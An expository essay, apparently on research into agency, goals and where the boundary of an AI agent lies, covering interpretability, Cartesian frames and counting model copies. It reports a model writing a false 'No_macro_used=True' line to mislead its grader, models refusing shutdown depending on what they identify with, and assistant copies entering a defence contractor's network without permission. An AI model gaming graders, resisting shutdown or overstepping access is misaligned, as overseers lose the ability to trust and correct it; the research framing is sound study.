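Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer with an experiment on reward. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Normally it gave one, but when the prompt also contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it nearly always gave an even number. It never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations for a single symbol at the end of the code. Odd answers became much more common, and random changes had less effect. This is more convincing than the rhyme experiment because the edit concerned only the reward, and the model still had to work out that it should now choose an odd number.

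The edit changed what the model believed would earn the reward, so the result also suggests that the model was trying to earn it. This is some of the better evidence for a goal inside a language model, although researchers inferred the goal from how the belief affected behaviour and did not locate it directly. The model's behaviour in this setting was also sensitive to details of the prompt.

Developers care most about goals that a model does not mention. In one training run, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer ones). It used one anyway and added a line that read "No_macro_used=True". Descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, an aim that did not appear in the model's own text. No intervention confirmed this reading. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers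 had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read such descriptions found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools, sometimes without seeing the data that caused it.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the describer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring points were more reliable than those that did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check this only for claims about the text, because they had no direct way to check claims about what the model thinks or wants. They indirectly tested one such claim, that a model suspects it is being tested, by varying how realistic the tests looked. As one would expect, the suspicion appeared in the descriptions less often when the tests were more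 realistic.

Descriptions of goals call for further caution because the describer starts as a copy of a language model, which learned to write from people who constantly explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. It may write that a model wants to mislead a grader when a description that doesn't mention wanting would have reconstructed the activations equally well. In that case the intentional stance comes from the describer, much as it comes from the biologist who says that a bacterium seeks sugar.

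### Separate modules or shared machinery

None of these networks clearly has the separate world model and search process that Wentworth's conjecture requires. In the Sokoban network, the weights that build the plan by extending routes also encode where a pushed box ends up, which is part of a world model. This resembles Flint's program, which plans without a separate model of the world. Wentworth's search process must also accept different kinds of goals. The Sokoban network accepts new target positions, but there is no sign that it could accept a different kind of goal, such as pushing every box into a corner.

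Representations are also spread out. Beliefs about one of the sources in the 2024 experiments appeared only when all the layers were taken together, and the eleven cheese channels in the maze network were redundant, so changing a few of them had only a partial effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that their rhyme edits often failed because the plan is spread over several words or matters most in another layer. The strongest evidence of separation is that beliefs about five sources occupy directions at right angles to one another, so one could change any of these beliefs without disturbing the rest. But they all occupy the same activations, and this evidence doesn't show that beliefs are separate from plans.

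In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons make sense as they are. Many researchers believed that a typical neuron responds to a jumble of unrelated things, which is why they use sparse autoencoders to untangle them. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which looks like a jumble only to someone who has not seen it develop. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

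Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if the percentages are right, we could know what every neuron responds to and still not know whether some neurons together form a planner. The Sokoban channels were easy to label one by one, but the planning became clear only when Taufeeque and colleagues studied the weights between them.

### Interpretability in late 2026

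The two best-known industry teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had aimed to break networks down into understandable components and explain how these work together, but a complete account proved difficult. It now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

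Part of the reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so their text reveals less about what they are doing. Investigators also need to explain incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide what they had done, which often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time. According to Lindsey, translating activations into text has turned out to be tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it in its products. The team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence against a misaligned model.

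## The argument that agency depends on the observer's choices

Most methods for finding agents start from somebody's choice, such as which variables to measure or which goals to consider. People who inspect a trained network, for example, take its boundary from the engineers who built it. Some researchers conclude that there are no facts about agents until an observer has made such choices. If so, two observers who choose differently could disagree about whether something is an agent without either being wrong.

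The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person feeling their way around a dark room with a stick. If they grip it firmly, they feel the furniture at its tip and the stick seems part of them, but if they hold it loosely, they feel the stick itself as another object in the room. Abel and colleagues cite the stick as something that may or may not belong to the agent, depending on the activity.

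*The Extended Mind* (Andy Clark and David Chalmers, 1998) discusses a similar case about memory. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Otto walks to 53rd Street wherever we draw the boundary around him. But if we draw it at his skin, the address is an input that he has yet to receive before he looks, whereas if we include the notebook, it is already one of his beliefs.

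Both cases suggest that the skin doesn't reliably mark where an agent ends, but neither implies that observers can put the boundary wherever they like. The person in Bohr's example changes their grip, which is a physical difference. Clark and Chalmers include the notebook because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it. A directory in a distant library would not meet the first two conditions. On their view, an observer who left out the notebook would be mistaken.

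### Moving the boundary of a learning system

In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a reinforcement learning program that learns to play Atari games from the screen. Programmers usually shrink each image before passing it to the neural network. We can count the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of the environment. The program runs identically either way, but several quantities that researchers use to describe it depend on which we choose.

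Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one possible action, which earns a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner cannot tell them apart, so it predicts 0.5 in both. The *Bellman error* is the gap between a predicted value and the value implied by the next reward and the predicted value of whatever follows. Here nothing follows, so it is just the error in predicting the average reward. If the agent merges the two situations, the environment still contains both, and the error is 0.5 in each. If the environment merges them, the agent faces a single situation with an average reward of 0.5, and the error is zero.

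| | Agent does the blurring | Environment does the blurring |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Bellman error | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward that a standard theorem guarantees | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best policy can change too. Suppose a player takes one of two roads to a door, which is either green or red, and wins by pressing the button of the same colour. The first road leads to a green door 90 per cent of the time, the second 50 per cent of the time. The player's camera shows green and red as the same grey. If the camera is part of the environment, the best policy is to take the first road and press green, which wins 90 per cent of the time. If the camera is part of the agent, the environment supplies the colour, and the best policy is to press the matching button, which always wins on either road. Jiang uses a similar example to show that a learner may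 gain nothing from watching an expert who can see more than it can. In this game, an expert who sees the colour has no reason to prefer the first road.

Wherever we draw the boundary, any fixed policy still earns the same average reward from the start of the game, and the learning algorithm still takes the same steps. Jiang also proves a performance guarantee for one common algorithm, and this guarantee does not depend on the boundary. Its assumptions involve only the predictions the learner can make and averages over data it could collect. In the example with two situations, the guarantee is 0.5, which is correct.

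The quantities that change all compare the system with an ideal player, and the boundary determines how much that player can see. In the extreme case, if we treat a game's random-number generator as part of what the environment reveals, the ideal player knows every random outcome in advance. The choice of boundary affects which goals we infer, because many methods assume that an agent does roughly what is best for it. If the camera is outside the boundary, a player who always presses green looks like a sensible player with a poor view. If the camera is inside, the same player seems to ignore half of the evidence, or not to care about matching the door.

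### Redrawing a table of choices

Scott Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) formalizes the choice of boundary as a *Cartesian frame*, a table in which each row is an option the agent could choose, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the world that results. In Garrabrant's first example, a person decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

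| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in the rain | umbrella in the sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in the rain | no umbrella in the sun |

Let $S$ be the set of worlds with some property, and write $a\cdot e$ for the world that results from option $a$ and environment $e$. The agent can *ensure* the property if

$$\exists a\;\forall e:\;a\cdot e\in S,$$

which means that at least one row lies entirely within $S$. It can *prevent* the property if at least one row lies entirely outside $S$, and it *controls* the property if it can do both. The person in the table controls whether they have an umbrella but not whether it rains. They can ensure that they stay dry, by taking the umbrella, but they cannot prevent it, because without an umbrella they still stay dry in the sun. So they do not control whether they stay dry.

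We can now redraw the boundary without changing the four worlds.

| What counts as the agent | Rows | Columns | What the agent controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 2 | 2 | whether there is an umbrella |
| The weather | 2 | 2 | whether it rains |
| The person and the weather together | 4 | 1 | anything that differs between the four worlds |
| A powerless bystander | 1 | 4 | nothing |

To make the weather the agent, we swap the rows and columns, which the theory allows for every table.

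Garrabrant also defines observation through choice. The person observes whether it is raining if, for any two of their options, they also have the option of taking the first in the rain and the second in the sun. Looking out of the window would add two rows to the original table, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny". The person would then control whether the umbrella matches the weather, as well as whether they carry it. Under the theory, either choice can equally well be treated as basic, though most people would call carrying an umbrella the basic action and matching the weather a policy built from it.

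An agent cannot observe something it controls if the table has at least one column. If the person could both observe and control whether they had an umbrella, they could choose to carry one exactly when they were not carrying one. Moving more of the world inside the boundary can therefore turn things an agent observes into things it controls. The person and the weather together control everything and observe nothing useful. The bystander counts as observing everything, because someone with only one option trivially follows every rule of the form "do this if it rains and that if it doesn't".

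Other choices besides the boundary also affect control. In the slides *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the person is born. Every row now contains the meteor's world, so the person can no longer guarantee having an umbrella and controls nothing, although their options in the rain and the sun are the same as before. The level of detail matters too. In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah imagines that Alice and Bob can each press a button, and that worlds are distinguished only by whether anyone pressed it. Alice can ensure that the button is pressed but cannot prevent it, because Bob might press it, and the same is true of Bob. Only the two together control the outcome. If worlds are also distinguished by who pressed the button, Alice controls whether she did.

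It is sometimes possible to translate one table into another. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a later paper, use a pair of functions. One function, $g$, turns each option $a$ of the first agent into an option of the second. The other, $h$, turns each state $f$ of the second environment into a state of the first. Both routes must lead to the same world:

$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f,$$

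where the dot stands for the first table and the star for the second. If such a pair exists, the second agent is at least as powerful as the first. In their example, a driver discovers a new road, and the old table translates into the new one because the old roads are still available. With the umbrella, the bystander's table translates into the person's, and the person's into the table for the person and the weather together. There is no translation between the person's table and the weather's in either direction, because each controls something that the other does not.

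Shah points out that the theory starts from free choice, so one cannot apply it directly to deterministic physical laws, and that one cannot use it to find the agents in a neural network. One can write a table in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, an example Shah picked because nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent. The theory works out what follows from a boundary, but it gives no reason to prefer the person's table to the atmosphere's.

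### From four conditions to a reference frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends the argument from boundaries to agency as a whole. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each of the four conditions they adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues. Together, these choices make up a *reference frame*.

1. An agent has a boundary. Nearly every agent has several plausible ones, and Jiang's result shows that important quantities change with the choice.
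2. An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, whereas a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not seem to be the source of its fall. But to test this, an observer has to choose causal variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own test depends on that choice.
3. An agent has a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour at all. The observer therefore needs some principle for separating meaningful goals from empty ones.
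4. An agent adapts. Consider a fixed policy that gives different actions for different inputs. It adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the observer has to specify what.

A system is an agent only if it meets all four conditions, so Abel and colleagues conclude that whether it is an agent depends on the reference frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they offer neither a formal proof nor a precise definition of a reference frame. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest Dennett's idea of usefulness might lead to a rule that favours frames with more predictive or explanatory power.

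Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs further support. A system might meet each condition in some frame but never meet all of them in the same frame, in which case it would not be an agent in any frame. To rule this out, Abel and colleagues would have to show that observers can combine the choices freely. That is doubtful, because choosing a boundary also limits which variables can be the system's actions. The conclusion also covers every measurement of agency, while the premises cover only "nearly all" agents, "many" systems or some cases. A healthy adult, for instance, may well be an agent in every frame that anyone would seriously defend.

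The third and fourth premises seem to be partly about what words mean. Two people can agree that someone is 180 centimetres tall and disagree about whether that counts as tall. Similarly, people can agree that the policy's output varies with its input and that its rule never changes, and disagree only about whether to call this adapting. Abel and colleagues expect their argument to hold however people define agency, but in this example the disagreement disappears once people agree on what "adaptive" means.

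The first premise has a different weakness. Otto alone and Otto with his notebook are two different systems. If both are agents, the observer's choice of boundary determines which one we are asking about, and each question can still have an objective answer. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument does not depend on boundaries alone. It then depends largely on the choice of causal variables, which is harder to dismiss because it can change the result even after everyone has agreed which object to test and what "agent" means.

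### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject this conclusion, objecting in a footnote that it makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They also distrust tests based on behaviour, because a system might imitate an agent without being one, and people might then wrongly hold it responsible. They propose instead to measure how a system transforms information, and they distinguish three classes. In the table, which omits random errors, $I_t$ is the input at time $t$ and $R_t$ is the output.

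| Class | Equation | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| I | $R_t=\alpha_t I_t$ | scales its input by an amount that does not depend on the input |
| II | $R_t=\mathcal T[I_t]$ | transforms its input by a fixed rule, which may use memory |
| III | $R_t=\mathcal T_t[I_t]$, with $\mathcal T_{t+1}=\mathcal G(\mathcal T_t,R_t)$ | changes its rule in response to its own output |

Kagan and colleagues regard membership of Class III as necessary but not sufficient for agency. To show that the classes are measurable, they simulated one device from each, fed it a smoothly oscillating input and plotted its output against its input. A simple thermostat produced two straight lines. A memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, produced a loop that it retraced in every cycle. Its output depended on recent inputs in a way that did not change. A modified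 memristor that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity produced a loop that drifted over time.

Once someone has chosen the input and output, anybody can repeat these measurements and get the same result, but assigning a system to a class takes further choices. The ordinary memristor's resistance changes constantly, but Kagan and colleagues place it in Class II because fixed equations govern the change. Fixed equations also govern how the modified memristor adjusts its sensitivity. If we count the sensitivity as part of its internal state, it becomes a Class II device with a larger memory. The fourth premise of the argument they reject involves the same choice about what to count as internal state.

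They also assign a system to the highest class of anything it contains, so enlarging the boundary can raise a system's class but never lower it. For example, they suggest that some people with blindsight, who respond to things they are not aware of seeing, may process this information in a Class II way. Drawing the boundary around the whole brain would put the system in Class III. A rock with a bird sitting on it would also be in Class III.

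Thermostats are hard to place even with a fixed boundary. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. A thermostat that turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 22 needs memory, because at 20 degrees the heater could be either on or off. The thermostat in their simulation avoids this problem only because a timer controls its switch regardless of the input.

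### Patterns that only some descriptions reveal

Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) shows how agency could be objective even though observers choose how to describe the world. Suppose a picture made of 900 dots shows five black squares alternating with four white ones, and someone flips each dot with a probability of one in ten. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits, but "alternating squares, with these exceptions" takes only about 420 bits plus a short description of the squares. If the probability is one half, the list of exceptions takes 900 bits, and mentioning squares saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, even if no one has thought of that description or has the concepts it uses, such as that of a square.

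Dennett then considers an observer of the Game of Life who thinks only in terms of cells and has to calculate every cell at every step. An observer who recognises gliders can predict where they will go with far less effort, but will sometimes be wrong when something gets in a glider's way. Dennett also imagines a vast arrangement of gliders that works as a computer and plays chess. Someone who treats it as a player that wants to win can predict its moves without tracking the gliders. The observer chooses whether to think in cells, gliders or chess moves, but that choice doesn't affect how much work each description saves.

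This suggests a way to choose a reference frame. Saying that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock predicts nothing beyond what "it is a rock" predicts, so there is no reason to adopt that frame. To make the idea precise, we have to decide how to measure what a frame saves. The rule of the Game of Life and the starting grid describe the chess computer's whole future in relatively few bits. Treating the computer as a chess player helps mainly by saving calculation, which a measure of description length alone would miss. Dennett also accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, each tolerating different errors, and that there may be no further fact about which is right.

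### The comparison with velocity

Physicists need a reference frame before they can state a velocity. A passenger who walks forward at 2 metres per second on a train travelling at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 2 relative to the train and 32 relative to the ground. Nobody concludes that velocity is a matter of perspective. If the train's velocity is $u$, the rule

$$v_{\text{ground}}=v_{\text{train}}+u$$

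converts one answer into the other, and all observers agree about whether the passenger reaches the dining car. Kagan and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't follow. Agency could depend on a frame and still be an objective relation between a system and that frame.

But the frames Abel and colleagues describe are much looser than those in physics. Their account has no rule for converting a judgement about agency from one frame to another. In physics, a collision that happens in one frame happens in every frame, but their account does not rule out a frame in which the rock has a goal. If every frame is acceptable, almost anything will be an agent in some frame and not in another, so asking whether something is an agent becomes meaningless.

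The comparison works better for boundaries alone. Garrabrant's translations convert some tables into others, and the average reward of a fixed policy is the same across Jiang's boundaries, much as everyone agrees about the dining car. Goals can also survive a change of boundary. If Bohr's person is heading for the door, that is their goal whether we draw the boundary at the hand or at the tip of the stick. If someone locks the door, we would expect them to look for another way out in either case. Kenton and colleagues' actor and critic are a harder case because the goals change when we treat the two as one agent, but both models still imply the same effects of interventions.

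When two frames make different predictions, an experiment can show which is better. The choice is harder when frames ascribe different goals but predict the same behaviour. Suppose biologists found a way to add phosphate groups to the sensors of Wentworth's simplified *E. coli* without adding sugar. The cell would keep swimming. If its goal is a high phosphate count, it is achieving it, and if its goal is sugar, it wrongly believes that sugar is increasing. Everything this simplified cell does depends on the count, so no experiment on the cell alone would distinguish the two descriptions. An observer could still prefer the sugar description because sugar explains why the mechanism evolved, but would have to decide whether to take facts about the cell's ancestors into account.

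## What counts as the agent in AI systems now in use

When someone asks an AI assistant to book a cheap train to Leeds, several things could count as the agent. The user would probably pick the assistant, which has a name and a manner, keeps notes about the user in a database, and may hand some of the work to copies of itself. The trained weights behind it serve many other people at the same moment, on chips that each handle parts of several conversations. Engineers know where each of these things begins and ends, but each choice of boundary attributes the beliefs and goals to a different thing.

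| Candidate | Beliefs | Goals | Memory | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | general knowledge | tendencies left by training | nothing since training | none until a computer runs them |
| One running copy on a chip | those of many conversations at once | a mixture of many users' tasks | whatever is loaded at the time | fragments of many replies |
| One conversation | what the user has said, plus general knowledge | the task in hand | the transcript | the replies |
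| The character | the opinions it expresses | the values it shows | none of its own | anything said in character, in any conversation |
| Model with tools and memory | the above, plus stored notes | standing instructions and current tasks | files that outlast the conversation | emails, purchases, running code |
| Group of copies | spread among the members | a shared aim, if there is one | messages and shared files | the combined work |

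Engineers do not agree on what counts as an agent. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), some writers use the word for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over what happens next. The paper holds that the prompt makes an agent what it is and that the model is in principle interchangeable, whereas anyone who inspects a network's weights for goals assumes nearly the opposite.

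### Chalmers's thread

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers calls the things people talk to "quasi-agents". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has that belief, whether or not it really believes anything. Chalmers says such states are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them too (quoted in Congdon, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, 2025). Defining quasi-beliefs by behaviour lets him ask which thing has them without first deciding whether it has a mind.

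In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list five requirements that Chalmers sets for the thing we talk to. It must process our messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single unified system. Its apparent beliefs and desires must also be coherent and match the ones it seems to have when we talk to it.

The weights don't qualify as the agent because they are an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. A particular piece of hardware doesn't qualify either, because a company may process one message on a server in New York and the next on a server in Texas, and each server also handles other people's conversations. A *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs on one conversation regardless of hardware, is a better candidate. But some products switch models partway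 through a conversation, for example to a slower one for a hard question, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore settles on the *thread*, a series of instances in which each inherits the conversation so far from the previous one. On this view, two people using the same assistant at once are talking to different quasi-agents.

### One model or several

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance because a language model carries information forward inside the network during a conversation. As the model reads each word, it stores numbers that summarise what it has worked out, and it retrieves the relevant ones when it predicts later words. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 earlier positions draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier processing, each carrying 128 numbers. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued that little besides the transcript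 connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the appearance of a lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the links carry far more than the transcript does, including unwritten plans, such as a plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit".

A different model can't use these stored numbers, so it has to read the transcript from the beginning and compute its own. If it took over just after the words "His hunger", it might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. When the same model moves to another server, it usually recomputes the numbers too, but they come out almost identical, so it plans to use "rabbit" again.

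Congdon imagines switching between two models at every word of a conversation. He expects the replies to remain coherent, though he has not tried it. If he is right, much of the coherence that makes a conversation look like the work of one agent comes from the transcript, which is a reason to count the conversation thread as the agent.

Each view suits a different kind of goal. The request for a cheap train is in the transcript, so the next model receives it, and we can sensibly say that the thread pursues that goal. But if a model had formed an unwritten plan to steer the user towards one rail company, changing the model would end that plan unless the new model happened to form the same one. Anyone looking for hidden aims therefore has to know which model produced which words.

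### The character

The same weights can also produce different characters. Anthropic has proposed a "persona selection model", which compares a language model to an author or actor who can simulate many characters and treats the assistant as one of them. *The Pando Problem* imagines a mischievous, sneaky character called "Fraud" that runs on the same weights as the polite Claude.

Beckmann and Butlin review evidence that characters have real effects inside the network. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and then gave misaligned answers to half of a set of test questions, some of them expressing hostility to humans. Versions trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers. Other researchers found an internal direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. With the ordinary assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a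 phishing email, but with an "evil" character it was high for phishing. A preference read from the network while the assistant is speaking may therefore belong only to the assistant, so Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates to the list: the stretch of a conversation in which one character is active, and all such stretches taken together across a model's conversations.

Researchers disagree about whether the character has goals or is only a story about something that has goals. In an exchange reported in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Chalmers argues that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than plays it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asks what the model is doing, in that case, when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that personas are fictional characters that the model generates, partly on the grounds that it is unclear how training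 would give a model the persona's mental states.

Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, gives a reason not to treat a character as an individual. Another model, or a person writing a parody, can reproduce Claude's way of responding, just as a guitarist can play in David Gilmour's style without being Gilmour. A conversation can also continue after its character has changed. If a character is not an individual, knowing the character helps to predict which goals will appear, but we still have to identify the system pursuing them.

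### What the model takes "I" to mean

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) show that a small amount of training changes how a model answers when asked what "I" refers to, and that the answer affects what the model chooses. They trained separate versions of each of five open-weight models to identify "I" with the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to and what would end it, from which Hao and Ho had removed anything that expressed a wish or a value.

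They then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things permanently. Every version became more likely to refuse when the proposal would end whatever it identified with. Refusals rose by 45 percentage points for the version that identified with its weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Most other refusals became less common, so resistance did not rise in general.

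They also asked whether an identical deployment elsewhere was the model itself. The untrained models almost never said yes. Versions that identified with a running process never did, while those that identified with their weights said yes 70 per cent of the time. These versions approved a shutdown 74 per cent of the time if an identical deployment would take over the work, but only 18 per cent if the replacement was an unrelated model. Where these systems drew the boundary around themselves therefore affected their behaviour, even though an observer might think of that boundary as a free choice.

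In these tests, the models only chose between labelled options. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model answering such questions has no tools, no memory and no earlier events to take into account, and that someone else has already worked out the possible actions. A model that refuses deletion on a questionnaire might do nothing about it when it has access to a real server, or might do something that was not among the options.

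### Agents in pieces

An effective agent needs a goal, some awareness of its situation, a way to plan and an ability to act. A person has all four, but people also divide them among themselves. A patient may rely on a doctor for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan, and an executor acts on the wishes of someone who has died. These four parts are easier to separate in software.

Suppose a café owner writes the instruction "never run out of milk, and spend as little as possible". Every morning a program counts the cartons and sends a language model the instruction, the count, the suppliers' prices and a record of past orders. The model outputs an order, and the program places it.

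| Ingredient | Where it is | What happens if someone replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | the owner's instruction | the system buys something else, or buys it differently |
| Awareness | the carton count, prices and records | it makes sensible orders for the wrong situation |
| Planning | the language model | it pursues the same goal well or badly |
| Ability to act | the program and its supplier accounts | the same orders go elsewhere, or nowhere |

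The whole system behaves like an agent. If a supplier starts delivering half of what the café orders, the shortfall appears in the records, and a competent model will order more or choose another supplier. No component does this alone. The program would place any order it received, and the model would plan just as readily for a rival café. The owner is certainly an agent, but if she sold the café and forgot to turn the program off, the system would keep ordering milk that nobody wanted.

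Even when a system is split into separate components, one of them may contribute more than its intended part. If training had left the model with a slight preference for one dairy, its plans would favour that dairy while appearing to serve the owner's goal. This preference would be harder to detect than an instruction in a text file because it would be hidden in the weights.

It can also be unclear whether a memory belongs to the agent. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) notes that outside systems may supply a memory that the running model neither created nor maintains. If the café's records are always in the prompt and the model relies on them, they meet much the same standard as Otto's notebook and belong to the agent. But the owner or the software company can rewrite them overnight. An investigator who examined only the model would miss the easiest way to change what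 the system believes.

### Groups of copies

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI assistant that offers to speed up someone's home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. Together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The copies start with identical weights, but each has its own task and memory, so there could be one culprit or dozens.

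Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals, and they illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to everything Betty does, and the law must treat them as one agent. The same reasoning applies to shutdown. If all copies of a model share a goal, ending one conversation does little to set that goal back, so a copy has little reason to resist. A copy may have a reason to resist if each conversation has its own goal.

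This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing the goals, which the investigator is trying to find out. Behaviour gives some clues. Acting alike is weak evidence of a shared goal, since copies may do so simply because they have the same weights. Street lamps also act alike, and a search of recorded data would merge them into one agent. The evidence is better if one copy fails and the others change what they are doing to make up for it.

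Copies can also become less alike over time. *OpenLife* (2026) describes language-model agents, running on more than one model, that operated alongside each other for months. In early April, the agents were almost indistinguishable in what they produced on their own initiative. The differences grew until mid-May and remained well above their starting level through June, but in group chat the agents always sounded alike. They also took on different social roles. One agent addressed the others most, and another stayed at the edge of the group. The researchers changed the agents' system prompts during this period, which may explain some of the divergence. Separate agents can also come to share a goal, as hundreds did in the attack on Hugging Face that Levine describes.

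### Whether "agent" is the wrong word

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, think the word "agent" is misleading. They call language-model systems "agentic", meaning that the systems give an impression of agency, and reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present are arguably only living things. In their view, a language model transforms large arrays of numbers, and words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics and may hide how the system works. They also cite critics who argue that these systems have no goals apart from their prompts.

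The point about arrays of numbers is too broad, because it applies equally to the chemistry of a bacterium or the cells of a brain. As with Dennett's chess computer, treating the café system as something that wants to keep milk in stock makes its next order much easier to predict. Self-production matters little for safety, as Levine's drone illustrates. The point about prompts is stronger, because the café's model has no goal involving milk until the program prompts it for an order. Calling the model "the milk agent" encourages people to look in its weights for a goal that is written in a text file.

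Arbel and colleagues ask whether Anthropic, when it aligns Claude, is aligning the base model, each specialised version or each conversation. The café example suggests that investigators could answer this for a particular goal by replacing one component at a time and seeing whether the goal remains. If orders favour the same dairy under different owners and programs but stop favouring it when the model changes, investigators should examine the model with more than one character active. If clearing the records removes the preference, they should find out who wrote the records. If the preference survives the replacement of any single copy in a group, the messages between the copies are a better place to look than inside any one copy.

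This can fail when a goal depends on a combination of parts. A model might favour the dairy only when an instruction mentions saving money and the records contain an old complaint about another supplier. Replacing the model, the instruction or the records would make the preference disappear, but testing each separately would find nothing wrong. Investigators would therefore have to test the whole system as the café runs it.
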